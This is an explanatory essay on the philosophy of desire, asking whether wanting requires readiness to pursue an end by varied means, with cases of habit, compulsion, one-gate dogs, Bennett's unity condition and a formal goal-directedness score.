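# Desire without behavioral flexibility: one available means, habit and compulsion

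## Why varied means are taken as a sign of wanting

Desire is the state of mind of wanting something. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what that state consists in, but many of them distinguish wanting from merely reacting by whether the behavior is flexible. A knee jerks the same way each time a doctor strikes it, whereas a thirsty person who finds the tap dry looks for a bottle. The flexibility requirement is the claim that a creature wants something only if it is ready to pursue it by different means as circumstances change. A means is an action, or a series of actions, by which the creature can reach its end. The requirement seems less obvious when applied to people and animals that seem to want something badly but have only one way of pursuing it, or pursue it the same way every time.

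The American psychologist William James gave the contrast its best-known form in *The Principles of Psychology* (James, 1918), a textbook first published in 1890. Iron filings fly to a nearby magnet and stick to it, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they stay pressed against the card and never move round its edge. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs over it or finds another way round. James wrote that with the filings "the path is fixed" and reaching the magnet is a matter of luck, whereas the lover keeps the same end and can change his path without limit. He drew the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog in an upturned jar of water. The bubbles rise and lodge beneath the jar's bottom, though moving a short way down to the rim would free them. The frog also swims up to the glass, but it then explores and eventually goes down and out under the rim.

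James based a test on this, calling the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means to them "the mark and criterion of the presence of mentality". Physiologists of his day already argued this way. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the stump moves about uselessly, and in many frogs the left foot reaches across to the spot after a pause. Pflüger and Lewes reasoned that a mere trigger mechanism would have kept firing the right leg, since pulling one trigger of a shotgun does not discharge the other barrel. They concluded that the frog had been moving its leg in order to get rid of the acid. James declined to say whether they were right, and noted that the frog's wiping movements are almost as regular as a jumping-jack's.

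James claimed that only acts which show a choice of means are "indubitable expressions of Mind", which leaves room for acts that express a mind less obviously. He also kept within psychology such things as buttoning a coat, playing the piano and saying one's prayers, which people first do with attention and later do automatically, to the same ends. He offered a way for an observer to tell that a mind is present, and it takes a further step to hold that readiness to vary one's means is part of what wanting *is*.

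### The action-based theory of desire

Philosophers usually infer wanting from varied means by way of the action-based theory, the most widely held account of desire. (Its rivals tie desire to pleasure, to seeming good, to attention or to learning from reward.) *Desire* (2009), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, develops the theory from G. E. M. Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". But people can want things they aren't trying to get. Janet may crave a mango when there are none in the house and she can't face going out. The theory therefore requires only a disposition, which is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, and Janet is disposed to get a mango even while she stays on the sofa.

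In the simple version of the theory, an organism desires an outcome *p* when it is disposed to act so as to bring *p* about. This version goes wrong because it doesn't require varied means, so a disposition to perform one act is enough. A woman with a stutter tends to act in a way that produces stuttering, so the simple version implies that she wants to stutter.

The usual repair is to add a belief clause, so that an organism desires *p* when it is disposed to do *whatever it believes* is likely to bring *p* about. This excludes the stutterer, because learning that strong coffee made her stutter more would not draw her to coffee. It includes Janet, who believes there is a mango in the fridge and is therefore disposed to go to the fridge. If she finds it empty, she becomes disposed to go to the shop, and if the shop is shut, to ask a friend. Her desire stays the same while her beliefs change,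 and her actions change with them. The variety arises because the condition covers every action *a*: if she believes that doing *a* would probably bring about *p*, then she has at least some disposition to do *a*.

Michael Smith gave this kind of theory its clearest statement in 1994. He described a desire as a set of dispositions to do one thing in one set of conditions, another thing in another, and so on, where the conditions include the person's other desires and her beliefs about which acts lead to which ends. *How Moral Knowledge Motivates*, a Durham University thesis, raises a difficulty for this formula. Infinitely many acts could quench a person's thirst in some situation, since one can imagine any number of contraptions of levers and buttons that deliver water. The thesis argues that a finite creature has only finitely many dispositions, so the desire to quench one's thirst can't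 be a collection of them with one for each means. This objection has some force against a literal list, but much less against a single general disposition to follow one's beliefs about means, which is how the encyclopedia states the theory. The thesis also concedes that people may have infinitely many beliefs, such as beliefs about which numbers are larger than three.

The general version, though, requires action to vary only as beliefs about means vary. Someone who believes there is only one way to get what she wants therefore meets the condition if she is disposed to take it. The flexibility requirement may also cover more, such as what she would do if she came to believe there was a second way, depending on how it is stated.

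Philosophers commonly hold that desire is necessarily linked to these dispositions. Wall (2009), in *Are there passive desires?*, calls it a "traditional, widespread and influential view" that having a desire entails being disposed to act in the ways one believes will bring about its object. Grant and Phillips-Brown, in *Getting what you want*, base an argument on a closely related principle, but allow that it may be contingent or may hold only for certain kinds of agent.

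### Plasticity and persistence

Philosophers of biology approach the same pattern without asking what the organism believes. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, traces the terms "plasticity" and "persistence" to the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Plasticity is reaching the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. Persistence is correcting a process to keep it on course when something disturbs it. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) gives the example of a beetle leaving a dung pile. The beetle is plastic because it gets away from the pile from any starting point on it. It is persistent if it resumes its outward path after a gust of wind turns it round.

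Romeo's flexibility differs from both of these, because he gives up one means and takes another. The beetle reaches its outcome from many starting points, but it may do so by walking every time. A creature could therefore be persistent, and plastic in the first half of Nagel's sense, and still fail the flexibility requirement. Some recent writers require less. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, list among the minimal conditions for goal-directed behaviour that the agent compensates for disturbances *or* deploys alternative strategies. An agent with a single strategy could meet this condition by making corrections as it goes.

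### Necessary, not sufficient

A necessary condition for something is one that it requires, and a sufficient condition is one that guarantees it. Oxygen is necessary for a fire but not sufficient.

Simple examples show that flexible-looking behaviour is not sufficient for desire. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, illustrate persistence with a homing torpedo that veers off after the noise of passing whales and swings back toward its target once they have gone. The human body holds the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent, which Nagel used as a textbook case of both plasticity and persistence, but blood has no desires. The *Portia* spider is a harder example because it looks so much like Romeo. It seems to survey the ground before setting off, and it hunts by detour even when this means losing sight of its prey. According to the experiments that Okasha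 describes, it picks a direction at each moment by a simple rule about whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view. The rule happens to produce a good route without any planning.

The belief clause also has a sufficiency problem. Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double fault, and whose nerves then dispose him to serve that way. He meets at least part of the condition for wanting to double fault, but he doesn't want to.

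None of this refutes the flexibility requirement, which is only the claim that wanting requires flexibility. A spider that takes detours but wants nothing is consistent with that claim. A counterexample would be a creature that wants something but has no readiness to pursue it by another means.

### Four things that can be rigid

To recognise such a case one has to know which part of the behaviour is inflexible, and there are at least four candidates.

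One kind of flexibility is in the choice of means. A commuter has always driven to work over the same bridge. One morning the bridge is closed, and although he knows about a tunnel a mile away, he stays at the barrier. He is like the iron filings that press against a card covering a magnet instead of going around it. The flexibility requirement excludes this kind of rigidity.

Another is the execution of a single means. Suppose a woman knows her door code only as a pattern her fingers make, and is stuck when the landlord fits a keypad with the numbers in a different order. She can't adjust that one performance, but she can ring a neighbour, so her choice of means is still flexible. More often the execution is flexible. As *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, a chapter on the history of the subject, points out, nobody moves the steering wheel in exactly the same way on two drives home.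 The chapter also describes an experiment by D. A. Macfarlane, who trained rats to swim through a maze to food, then put in a raised floor so that they had to wade. After one run to get used to it, they did as well as before, although the movements were quite different. Wading is a new means if the old one was swimming, but only a new way of carrying out the old one if that was the route through the maze. There may be no fact about this apart from how finely one chooses to divide up actions, and that will matter for any animal that always does "the same thing".

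The end itself can also be rigid. A child who has lost her stuffed rabbit wants that rabbit and will not take an identical one from the shop. This doesn't count against her wanting it, and James's picture requires the end to stay fixed while the means vary. But to an observer, a narrow end can look very like a narrow choice of means. Grant and Phillips-Brown describe Millie, who is eating a cookie and says she wants some milk. The only milk in the refrigerator has spoiled, and she doesn't drink it, though nothing stops her. On their account, her desire is satisfied only by drinking milk in certain ways, and drinking spoiled milk is not among them, so she isn't passing up an available means to her end, even though she seems to be.

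That seems right about Millie, but the same move is dangerous if made too freely. Somebody could say that the commuter at the barrier wants to get to work *over the bridge*, and then he has no second means to neglect. If every rigid routine counts as the flexible pursuit of a very specific end, the requirement no longer excludes anything. We need independent evidence about the end, such as whether the commuter is content once a colleague has driven him through the tunnel.

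People may also abandon their ends too easily. Okasha observes that when an action fails, people sometimes try another means and sometimes switch goals or give up. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, raise a similar problem for Smith, who held that a desire tends to endure when its owner perceives that its object has not come about. Their fair-weather fan, Sue, wants the 49ers to do well but stops wanting it when they start losing. A person like Sue may never try a second means, but that could be because she has lost the desire, which is different from having a desire and being unable to vary how she pursues it.

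The last candidate is the response to a change in the end's value. Suppose a man has coffee every day at eleven. A new medicine makes coffee taste foul to him, but a week later he still pours a cup at eleven. Psychologists test for this response with outcome devaluation, in which they make a reward worthless to an animal and then see whether the animal still works for it. Okasha reports the psychologist Anthony Dickinson's view that a rat that keeps pressing the lever after such treatment is acting purely from habit. But the fact that the man still pours coffee that is no longer worth drinking doesn't tell us what he would do if the machine broke. He might keep pressing the button, or he might walk to the café. An experiment on value is evidence about the choice of means only if we have some further reason to think that the two kinds of rigidity go together.

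### The problem cases

Some agents have only one way to get what they want, or none. A patient who can call for help only by pressing one button may want help as much as anyone.

Habit raises a different difficulty. In the technical sense, a habit is a learned response that a situation triggers and that does not adjust to the current value of its outcome. Yet a man who locks his front door every night without thinking would say, if asked, that he wants it locked.

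Compulsive wanting is motivation that continues despite serious bad consequences or against the person's own judgment. In his lecture notes *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Holton (2009) lists addictive and compulsive behaviour among the supposed counterexamples to Smith's theory of motivation. He borrows Quinn's example of a man who switches on every radio he can find but gets no pleasure or satisfaction from it, and asks whether we would say that the man wanted the radios on.

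## Three ways to state the requirement

A patient who can call for help only by pressing one button has never called for it in any other way. Whether she meets the flexibility requirement depends on what it means to be "ready" to use different means, which can be understood in three main ways. The record version requires that the creature has in fact reached its end by several means. The counterfactual version requires that it would use other means if they were open to it and it knew of them. The organization version requires that it has an inner make-up that would produce such variation. The patient fails the record version but may well pass the other two.

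### Two dogs and three gates

Suppose a yard has three gates, A, B and C, and each leads to a dog's food. Every morning the owner leaves each gate either open or shut, which makes eight possible settings. No dog could eat with all three gates shut, so seven of the eight are solvable. One dog goes through any open gate but prefers A. A second dog only goes to A, and lies down in front of it if it is shut.

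| Open gates | Flexible dog | Dog that only uses A |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | eats | eats |
| A, B | eats | eats |
| A, C | eats | eats |
| A | eats | eats |
| B, C | eats | goes hungry |
| B | eats | goes hungry |
| C | eats | goes hungry |
| none | goes hungry | goes hungry |

The flexible dog succeeds in all seven solvable settings. The other dog succeeds in four and fails in the three where A is shut and another gate is open. If the owner happened never to shut A, the two dogs' records would be identical.

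If both dogs are moved to a yard where gate A is the only gate, each eats when the gate is open and goes hungry when it is shut, and their records stay identical however long anyone watches. Neither dog has used a second means in this yard, so the record version, applied to their behavior there, implies that neither wants its food. The other two versions can still distinguish the dogs, because one would use a second gate if the owner cut one and the other would not, and presumably something inside the dogs accounts for this difference.

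The clause about knowledge matters too. A third dog that has never noticed B and C will also succeed in 4 settings out of 7, but its failures will come from ignorance. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Jonathan Bennett starts from the idea that a thinking system does what it thinks will get it what it wants, and a dog can't be expected to use a gate it doesn't know about. (Bennett also requires that the animal's varied behaviour have nothing simpler in common than the end it serves.) In a fair test, the experimenter would lead the dog through B a few times before shutting A. If the dog then still lies down in front of A, ignorance is no longer a good explanation.

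The philosopher Andrew Woodfield argued in 1976 that one can divide any causal path into many by describing it more finely. By that reasoning, the dog that only uses A has two means if it sometimes passes through the left side of the gate and sometimes through the right. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, replies that we should describe the outcome and the activity leading up to it at the same level of detail. That rules out the silliest cases, such as counting two starting points that differ by one molecule. A more practical answer for the gates is that the owner can shut B without shutting A. Two routes that an experimenter can block separately are different enough for a test of flexibility.

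### A record of success

The record version goes back to the British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who wrote about goals in the 1940s and 1950s. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) places him among theorists who tried to explain goal-directed behaviour through observable patterns, without mentioning aims or intentions. On these accounts, an observer attributes a goal to a system after seeing it reach some outcome by various paths and despite various disturbances. Lowell Nissen later called accounts of this kind "trial and success" theories.

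This version of the requirement has trouble with behavior that never reaches its goal. In 1963 Israel Scheffler described a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat seems to be after a mouse, but it catches nothing, so there is no successful path to observe, let alone several. Tugby calls this the problem of failure. It also arises for a badly adjusted machine that overshoots its target every time. In *Teleology*, Tugby adds the case of scientists who search for a chemical element that doesn't exist, where no path could lead to the goal.

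A defender of the record version could count other cats' records as evidence for this cat. Scheffler describes Braithwaite's evidence as observation of how "similar behavior" went in the past, and plenty of cats have caught mice after crouching at holes. But then the flexible dog's record could count for the dog that only uses A, since both are dogs, and the second dog would meet a requirement meant to exclude it. If only the records of dogs that behave as it does can count, it gains nothing.

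A record also leaves out any means that nobody has yet had occasion to use. *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* described rats that had learned to swim through a maze and then waded through it. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* reports that Gerd Sommerhoff observed the reverse change. A rat that has learned where the food is in a dry maze will swim to it if an experimenter floods the maze. Before the flood, the rat's record in the maze contains only running, but it would be odd to say that the rat began to want the food when the water came in.

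Scheffler considered whether Braithwaite could drop the demand for success, but thought this led to a new difficulty, because the behaviour alone no longer settles what the goal is. A cat that crouches and catches nothing might be waiting for a mouse or for a bird. Tugby gives the example of his baby son crying at night while his parents sleep through it. The baby may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle, and since nobody came, nothing that happened afterwards shows which.

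So a varied record is good evidence of readiness, but it makes a poor statement of what wanting requires.

### What the animal would do

The obvious repair is to ask what *would* have happened. Woodfield considered this repair on Braithwaite's behalf, though he did not hold the theory himself. In his formulation, the behaviour would have ended in the goal if certain obstacles had been absent, or if something essential had been present. At the empty mousehole, a mouse is missing. If one had come out, the cat would have gone after it, and if the mouse had run left rather than right, the cat would have turned left. The one-gate yard is not a problem either, because the flexible dog would go through gate B if it existed.

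Kodaj states the requirement roughly as a disposition to reach an outcome from many starting points and to change course in the face of obstacles. He takes it to be plainly necessary for having a goal. He describes a rat that is disposed to reach its food from only one entrance to a maze and starts scratching its ear if placed at any other. Such a rat, Kodaj argues, is not directed at feeding. But the example is persuasive largely because the rat scratches its ear. A rat that instead squealed and clawed at the wall nearest the food would be just as unable to get there, yet it would look hungry. Kodaj also writes that a rat which stops at obstacles it could overcome is "probably not hungry", and "probably" suits a piece of evidence better than a necessary condition.

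Tugby illustrates a more general problem with counterfactuals by comparing goals with ordinary dispositions. C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a device that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live now, but it isn't true that current would flow if a conductor touched it. A goal can likewise disappear in the circumstances that would test for it. Nissen described a man who has the goal of unlocking a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. In Tugby's version of the cat example, the owner would put down some salmon just as the mouse appeared, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse.

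The same thing can happen with a change of means. Suppose a bull stands behind gate B, and seeing it would make the flexible dog lose its appetite. The dog wants to eat while it trots toward the open gate A. But it would not use B if the owner shut A, because it would then look through B, see the bull and no longer want to eat.

David Lewis proposed handling dispositions like the wire's by asking what would happen if the object kept the inner property that underlies the disposition for long enough to respond. For Nissen's man, the question becomes whether he would try the lock if his state of mind stayed as it was. But it is hard to specify which parts of his state of mind must stay the same. Tugby points out that theorists like Braithwaite can't answer "his goal", since they are trying to explain what a goal is in other terms.

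That circle is less of a problem for the flexibility requirement, which need not define wanting. One could claim that if a dog wants its food, it would try another open gate that it knew about *for as long as it went on wanting the food*. This claim uses the notion of wanting twice, but it is still informative, and it is false if the dog that only uses A really does want its food.

Masks are harder to deal with. A mask stops a disposition from showing itself without removing it. Tugby borrows an example from Alexander Bird, in which a pile of uranium above its critical mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction. The pile keeps that disposition even when boron rods absorb the radiation and prevent the reaction. For a parallel case about goals, Tugby develops Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey that regularly wounds its prey instead of killing it. If strange shadows cast by the prey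 disorient the bird, killing can still be its goal even though it never kills.

Some of this trouble comes from requiring success. The counterfactual that Tugby examines requires that the cat would have caught the mouse, whereas the flexibility requirement needs only that the creature would try. The bird does try, and so would the man in another of Nissen's examples, who wants to lift a heavy weight but would pull a muscle as soon as he began. But a mask can also prevent the attempt. If the flexible dog is tied to a post beside gate A and has learned the length of its rope, it won't get up when the owner shuts A and opens B. Nobody would conclude that it had stopped wanting its food or had become inflexible like the other dog.

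Tugby objects that nobody can make the proviso in "the dog would go through B *unless something prevents it*" both precise and informative. Martin had already raised the same objection about dispositions. A list of everything that might get in the way would never end. If an obstacle is simply whatever stops the outcome, the claim means only that the outcome would happen unless something made it not happen, which is true of any outcome.

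The dog that only uses A would also go through B if its fixed routine didn't prevent it. If the routine counts as an obstacle, every creature meets this version of the requirement. If the rope counts and the routine doesn't, we need a reason for the difference. We can't say that obstacles must be outside the animal, because a sedative acts inside the flexible dog and would keep it lying down just as well as a rope. Much of the argument over habit and compulsion is about whether a rigid pattern of behaviour counts as an obstacle. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's suggestion that a disposition need only show itself in a suitable proportion of cases would loosen the requirement, but it wouldn't tell us what counts as an obstacle.

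Scheffler also objected that the cat at the mousehole would have gone after a bowl of cream if one had appeared, though it wasn't crouching there for cream. So a creature may not have a goal now even if it would pursue that goal in other circumstances. This objection matters less here because the flexibility requirement doesn't imply that such a creature has the goal.

### What the animal is like inside

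Even if somebody found the right proviso, Tugby would ask what makes the counterfactuals true. The two dogs in the one-gate yard behave alike, but only one would use a second gate if there were one. This difference can hardly be a bare fact. On the organization version, the requirement concerns whatever explains it.

This version handles the cases above well. The tethered dog keeps its organization while the rope holds it, and the man at the door keeps his until he sees the lock. Tugby holds a similar view, that having a goal is often a matter of having a real power directed at an outcome, whether or not the outcome ever comes about. On this view, facts about what the creature would do are symptoms of the power and do not constitute it.

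Ernest Nagel gave one account of the organization the requirement calls for. He described a system with several parts, in which a change in one part would by itself take the system out of its goal state, but other parts then change to make up for it. His model case was the Watt governor on a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, it spins a pair of arms outward, and the arms reduce the steam supply. Nagel added that the parts must be able to vary independently. If the governor is disconnected, for example, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. He wanted this condition to rule out a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, since nobody thinks the marble has a goal.

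Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tried to make the condition exact and found a counterexample at each step. If the system must depend on two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because its length varies with temperature as well as with the pull of its weight. If the system must have two independent *restoring* forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies. Requiring those forces to be coordinated excludes this pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles that keep the blood's water content steady, because each responds to the blood and not to the other.

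These attempts concern goals in general, and desire may require something more specific. A flexible dog presumably needs to remember where each gate leads and, when hungry, be able to use whichever memory fits that morning's situation. Frederick Adams proposed in 1979 that a goal-directed system contains an inner representation of its goal, as the position of a thermostat's dial might represent a temperature. A representation of a mouse would settle what Scheffler's cat was waiting for, but it would not make the cat flexible. Similarly, the dog that uses only A may remember its food vividly and still know only one way to get it. Someone who thinks this dog wants its food will probably point to the memory, while someone who doubts it will point out that the dog doesn't connect the food with the other gates.

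The organization version also risks being circular. If all we can say about the organization is that it is *whatever would make the dog use gate B*, we face the question about obstacles again. This version improves on the counterfactual one only if we can learn something about what is inside the animal in some other way.

### A score of zero

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal measure of goal-directedness that can be applied to a creature with only one option. The measure was designed partly with AI systems in mind, but the paper's running example is a mouse. The mouse's score is how much better we can predict its choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by supposing that it chooses at random.

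For each level of success the mouse could have, the calculation models the most random behaviour that achieves that level. It then takes the model that best predicts what the mouse actually does, averages the logarithm of the probability that model gives to the mouse's choices, and subtracts the same average for pure chance. If cheese lies to the left or the right and the mouse goes toward it 80 per cent of the time, the best model's average is −0.50. The average for a coin toss is log(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores log 2 = 0.69.

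MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score always lies within these limits:

0 ≤ score ≤ the sum, over all decisions, of log(number of options)

The upper limit is log *n* because the best possible model predicts every choice with certainty and scores log 1 = 0, while chance scores −log *n* when there are *n* options. If every decision has only one option, the limit is log 1 = 0, so the score is zero whatever the creature wants.

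To apply the formula to the dogs, we take food as the goal and the three gates as the options, and assume the seven solvable settings come up equally often. When one gate is open, the flexible dog's correct choice scores log 3, or 1.10. With two gates open it scores log(3/2), or 0.41, and with all three open it scores 0, because any choice would have succeeded. Its average over the seven settings is about 0.64. The dog that only uses A scores exactly 0. Each gate is open in 4 of the 7 settings, so a dog that picked gates at random would eat just as often. Assuming that the dog that only uses A is trying to get food therefore doesn't help predict which gate it will choose.

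In the yard with only gate A, both dogs score 0. The dog that only uses A therefore scores 0 in both yards, but for different reasons. With three gates, it could have shown that it was choosing gates to get food, and its choices didn't show that. With one gate, neither dog had that chance. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as a measure of the *evidence* for goal-directedness, and they warn that a lack of evidence "does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness". Even the zero in the three-gate yard doesn't prove that the dog wants nothing, because it might whine and scratch at gate A all morning, which the score doesn't include.

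The result also depends on what we count as an option and as a goal. If gate A stays open and we count lying down as an alternative to walking through it, a dog that walks through every day now gets log 2 = 0.69, though it still has only one way of reaching its food. (A dog that lies down every day also gets 0.69, because the measure gives the same score for consistently missing a goal as for consistently reaching it.) The score therefore requires an alternative, but not necessarily an alternative *means*. And if we take the goal to be going up to gate A, whether it is open or shut, the inflexible dog in the three-gate yard gets the maximum of 1.10. This is the same trick as saying that the commuter at the closed bridge wanted to get to work *over the bridge*.

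In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine a stone that craves cheese. The example leads up to their objections to the measure but isn't itself an objection. The stone can't move, so its best possible behaviour is the same as its random behaviour, and it scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that when zero is the only possible score, it is both the highest and the lowest, so it can't show that a mouse with no cheese within reach lacks the goal of getting some. A hungry dog whose only option is gate A also scores zero.

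## Agents with one means, or none

The dog in the one-gate yard has only one way to reach its food because of how the owner built the yard. The world, an agent's body, its knowledge, or its make-up can each limit it to a single means. Whether the agent meets the flexibility requirement depends more on why its means are limited than on how many it has.

### Where the limit lies

A woman smells smoke in a cellar with one staircase and runs up the stairs. Just as she is, she meets the counterfactual version of the flexibility requirement, because she would use a hatch in the wall if there were one, somebody had shown it to her, and fire blocked the stairs.

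The patient who can call for help only by pressing one button is limited by her body. If she got her voice back, she would shout. To suppose this, we have to imagine the woman herself changed, but only in what she is able to do. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017), distinguish a capacity from an inclination. Being capable of something is, roughly, being disposed to do it if one tries, and they argue that an inclination can survive when the capacity is gone. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires* (2007), generally opposes tying desire to action, but he agrees about paralysis, writing that part of what frustrates a paralyzed person is having dispositions that don't lead to actions.

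Limited knowledge is also harmless. A visitor knows only one way to the station, a path along the river, and one morning it is flooded. If somebody told him about the road over the hill, he would take it.

Suppose an animal's nervous system can produce only one routine for getting food. Like the dog that only uses gate A, it would ignore a second route even if somebody had led it that way or its legs were stronger. This animal fails the counterfactual version of the requirement, so if it wants its food, the requirement is false.

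Only a limit in the agent's make-up, then, is a problem for the view that desire requires behavioral flexibility. Such a limit can look like a limit in knowledge until somebody tries to teach the animal a second method. We also can't test the animal's flexibility by imagining it with a different nervous system, because it would then pass as easily as the woman in the cellar.

### Bennett's unity condition

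Jonathan Bennett uses a thermostat to give a reason for denying that an animal with a single fixed routine wants anything. We can say that the thermostat closes its switch because it "wants" the room to be near 68 degrees and "thinks" that closing the switch will warm the room. We can also say that the switch closes whenever its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens whenever it rises to 70. The second description covers the same behavior, and we can explain why it holds without mentioning 68 degrees as a goal. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett argues that when a single mechanical account matches the account in terms of wants in this way, the mechanical account should prevail and the other is false.

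His unity condition generalizes this. We can truly explain an animal's behavior by its wants only if a single account in terms of a goal covers some class of its actions and no single mechanical rule does. Such an account might be that each time, the animal did what it thought was the way to get food.

A mechanical rule, in this sense, links one sensory kind of cue to one motor kind of movement. It may include a few adjustable settings, such as distance and angle. "Evidence that food is within reach" is not a sensory kind, because a smell, a rustle and a footprint can all be such evidence but have nothing else in common. "Movement likely to get food" is not a motor kind either, because it includes running, digging and keeping still.

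Physiology can in principle explain every movement an animal makes. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, Bennett (1990) still defends this test, because talk of wants groups together events that have nothing in common physiologically. He imagines a physiologist trying to predict what an animal will do as a predator approaches. With perfect information, the physiologist could predict the exact movement of each limb, but with slightly less he could predict only that the animal will move toward a tree and make climbing-like movements. He couldn't predict that it will do something likely to save its life, because it might fall short of the tree or fail to hold on. An observer who knows what the animal wants can predict that it will do something likely to save its life, though perhaps not whether it will climb, swim or lie still. But the observer has no such advantage if a single rule ties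 one cue to one movement.

Bennett's example is a chameleon that flicks out its tongue and catches a fly. It seems to want the fly and to think that this is the way to get it. But suppose one fairly simple mechanism controls the whole performance, in which the fly's nearness sets off the tongue and its position sets the direction. Bennett expects thoughtful people to respond "Oh, so that's all it was!" and stop talking about what the chameleon wanted. Donald Davidson took him to mean that an animal could lose its claim to wants because scientists *discovered* a mechanism. Bennett replied that the claim depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anyone knows about it.

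He adds that the condition is "a matter of degree". We should reject the goal account if it coincides with one mechanism, and welcome it if the animal uses thousands. In many cases between these, talk of wants is "permissible but not very good". This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the account of the thermostat in terms of wants is *false*, since being false is different from being less permissible. He could mean that wanting itself comes in degrees, or only that our entitlement to talk about it does. On the first reading, an animal with three mechanisms wants things to some degree, while on the second, we are only entitled to some degree to say that it wants them.

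### One way of catching flies

In 1981, Christopher Peacocke rejected the unity condition because it implies that if a creature has only one way of catching flies, any explanation of its behavior in terms of what it wants is spurious.

Bennett treats the objection as an appeal to intuition, which would count against him if enough people shared it. He replies that it could be about either of two creatures. If the creature makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, he finds no strong intuition that it is pursuing a goal, and he would think worse of his theory if it implied that the creature had wants. If the creature makes one kind of movement in response to a wide variety of cues, it does look as though it is pursuing a goal. But then it also satisfies the unity condition, because no single rule connects all those cues with the movement. (Bennett dismisses the reverse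 arrangement, in which one simple cue sets off many different movements that all happen to be apt to catch the fly, as magic.)

Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, gives an example with many cues and one response. An animal makes a certain call whenever it sees a black patch against a clear sky. Further tests show that dozens of other kinds of stimulus also set off the call. These may have nothing in common, or they may share a hidden stimulus, such as a faint smell, in which case a simple rule is enough to explain the call. But if all they have in common is that each gives the animal evidence of a predator nearby, Bennett argues, we are entitled to say that the animal *thinks* there is a predator nearby.

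But the call itself never changes. A night watchman who rings the same bell whether he sees smoke, smells it or hears somebody shout "fire" has three ways of finding out about a fire and one means of warning people. Responding to many cues is therefore different from having many means, and the requirement Bennett has defended is not the flexibility requirement. His reply concedes a good deal to Peacocke. On Bennett's account, a creature that can catch flies with only one movement may still want flies, provided it can recognize its opportunities in enough different ways. Such a creature would be a counterexample to the flexibility requirement.

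The new requirement has its own problem, because responding to a variety of cues may show only that the animal believes something. A shy man blushes when he overhears a whisper about himself, catches a smirk in a mirror or reads a sarcastic message. These cues have nothing in common except that each is evidence that people are laughing at him. But he doesn't blush in order to get anything, and his belief may cause the blush as mechanically as a tap on the knee causes a reflex.

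Bennett's full formula helps exclude the blush because it requires evidence *that a certain movement will bring about the goal*. Bennett corrects his own example to fit, so that the animal calls because it wants its companions to be safe and thinks calling is a means to that. An experimenter could test this without giving the animal a second means, by showing it a hawk once when its companions are within earshot and once when it is alone. If it calls both times, its calls depend on evidence of hawks, and it may be no different from the man who blushes. If it calls only in company, whether it sees, hears or smells its companions, its calls depend on evidence that calling would do some good. Similarly, a fly-catcher that had learned about glass might keep its tongue in its mouth when a fly was behind a pane.

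A creature with only one means can still show that it is using it *as* a means, by holding back when the means wouldn't work. A thermostat can't do this, because it closes its switch at 66 degrees even if the heater is disconnected. Holding back in such cases seems to be much of what people look for when they ask whether an animal really wants something, and it doesn't involve any readiness to try something else.

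Even this may be too much to require. Suppose the patient with the button is now also blind and deaf, and feels only an occasional pain in her chest. She presses the button whenever she feels it. A rule as simple as the chameleon's covers everything she does, but nobody would conclude that she doesn't want help. Bennett could point to her earlier life, when she sought help in hundreds of ways. He could also say that the process inside her depends on her memories of nurses and is not a simple mechanism. The second answer seems better, but it means that to know what she wants, we would need to know how she is organized inside as well as her cues and movements, as the third version of the flexibility requirement implies.

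### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson describes intelligent creatures with no means at all. These Weather Watchers live rooted to the surface of their planet and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, emotions and beliefs but can't behave in any way. They can't perform mental acts either. Thoughts and images come to them, but they can't call any up. They know they can't change the weather, but Strawson claims they can still want it to be one way or another. If he is right, wanting doesn't require any means, or any readiness to use one.

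Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks Strawson's story of the Weather Watchers succeeds against the view that wanting is a disposition to act, though he questions Strawson's own proposal, which ties wanting to pleasure. Döring and Eker argue, against Strawson, that the Weather Watchers do have dispositions to act, and that they have wishes rather than desires.

The argument about dispositions starts from a principle much like the encyclopedia's belief clause, which Döring and Eker apply to mental acts as well. They imagine a Weather Watcher called Wendy, who is strongly in favor of a snow shower and averse to rain, and they compare two statements about her:

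- If Wendy thought that imagining a snow shower would help to bring one about, and if she could make herself imagine things, she would imagine a snow shower.
- If Wendy thought that imagining a rain shower would help to bring one about, and if she could make herself imagine things, she would imagine a rain shower.

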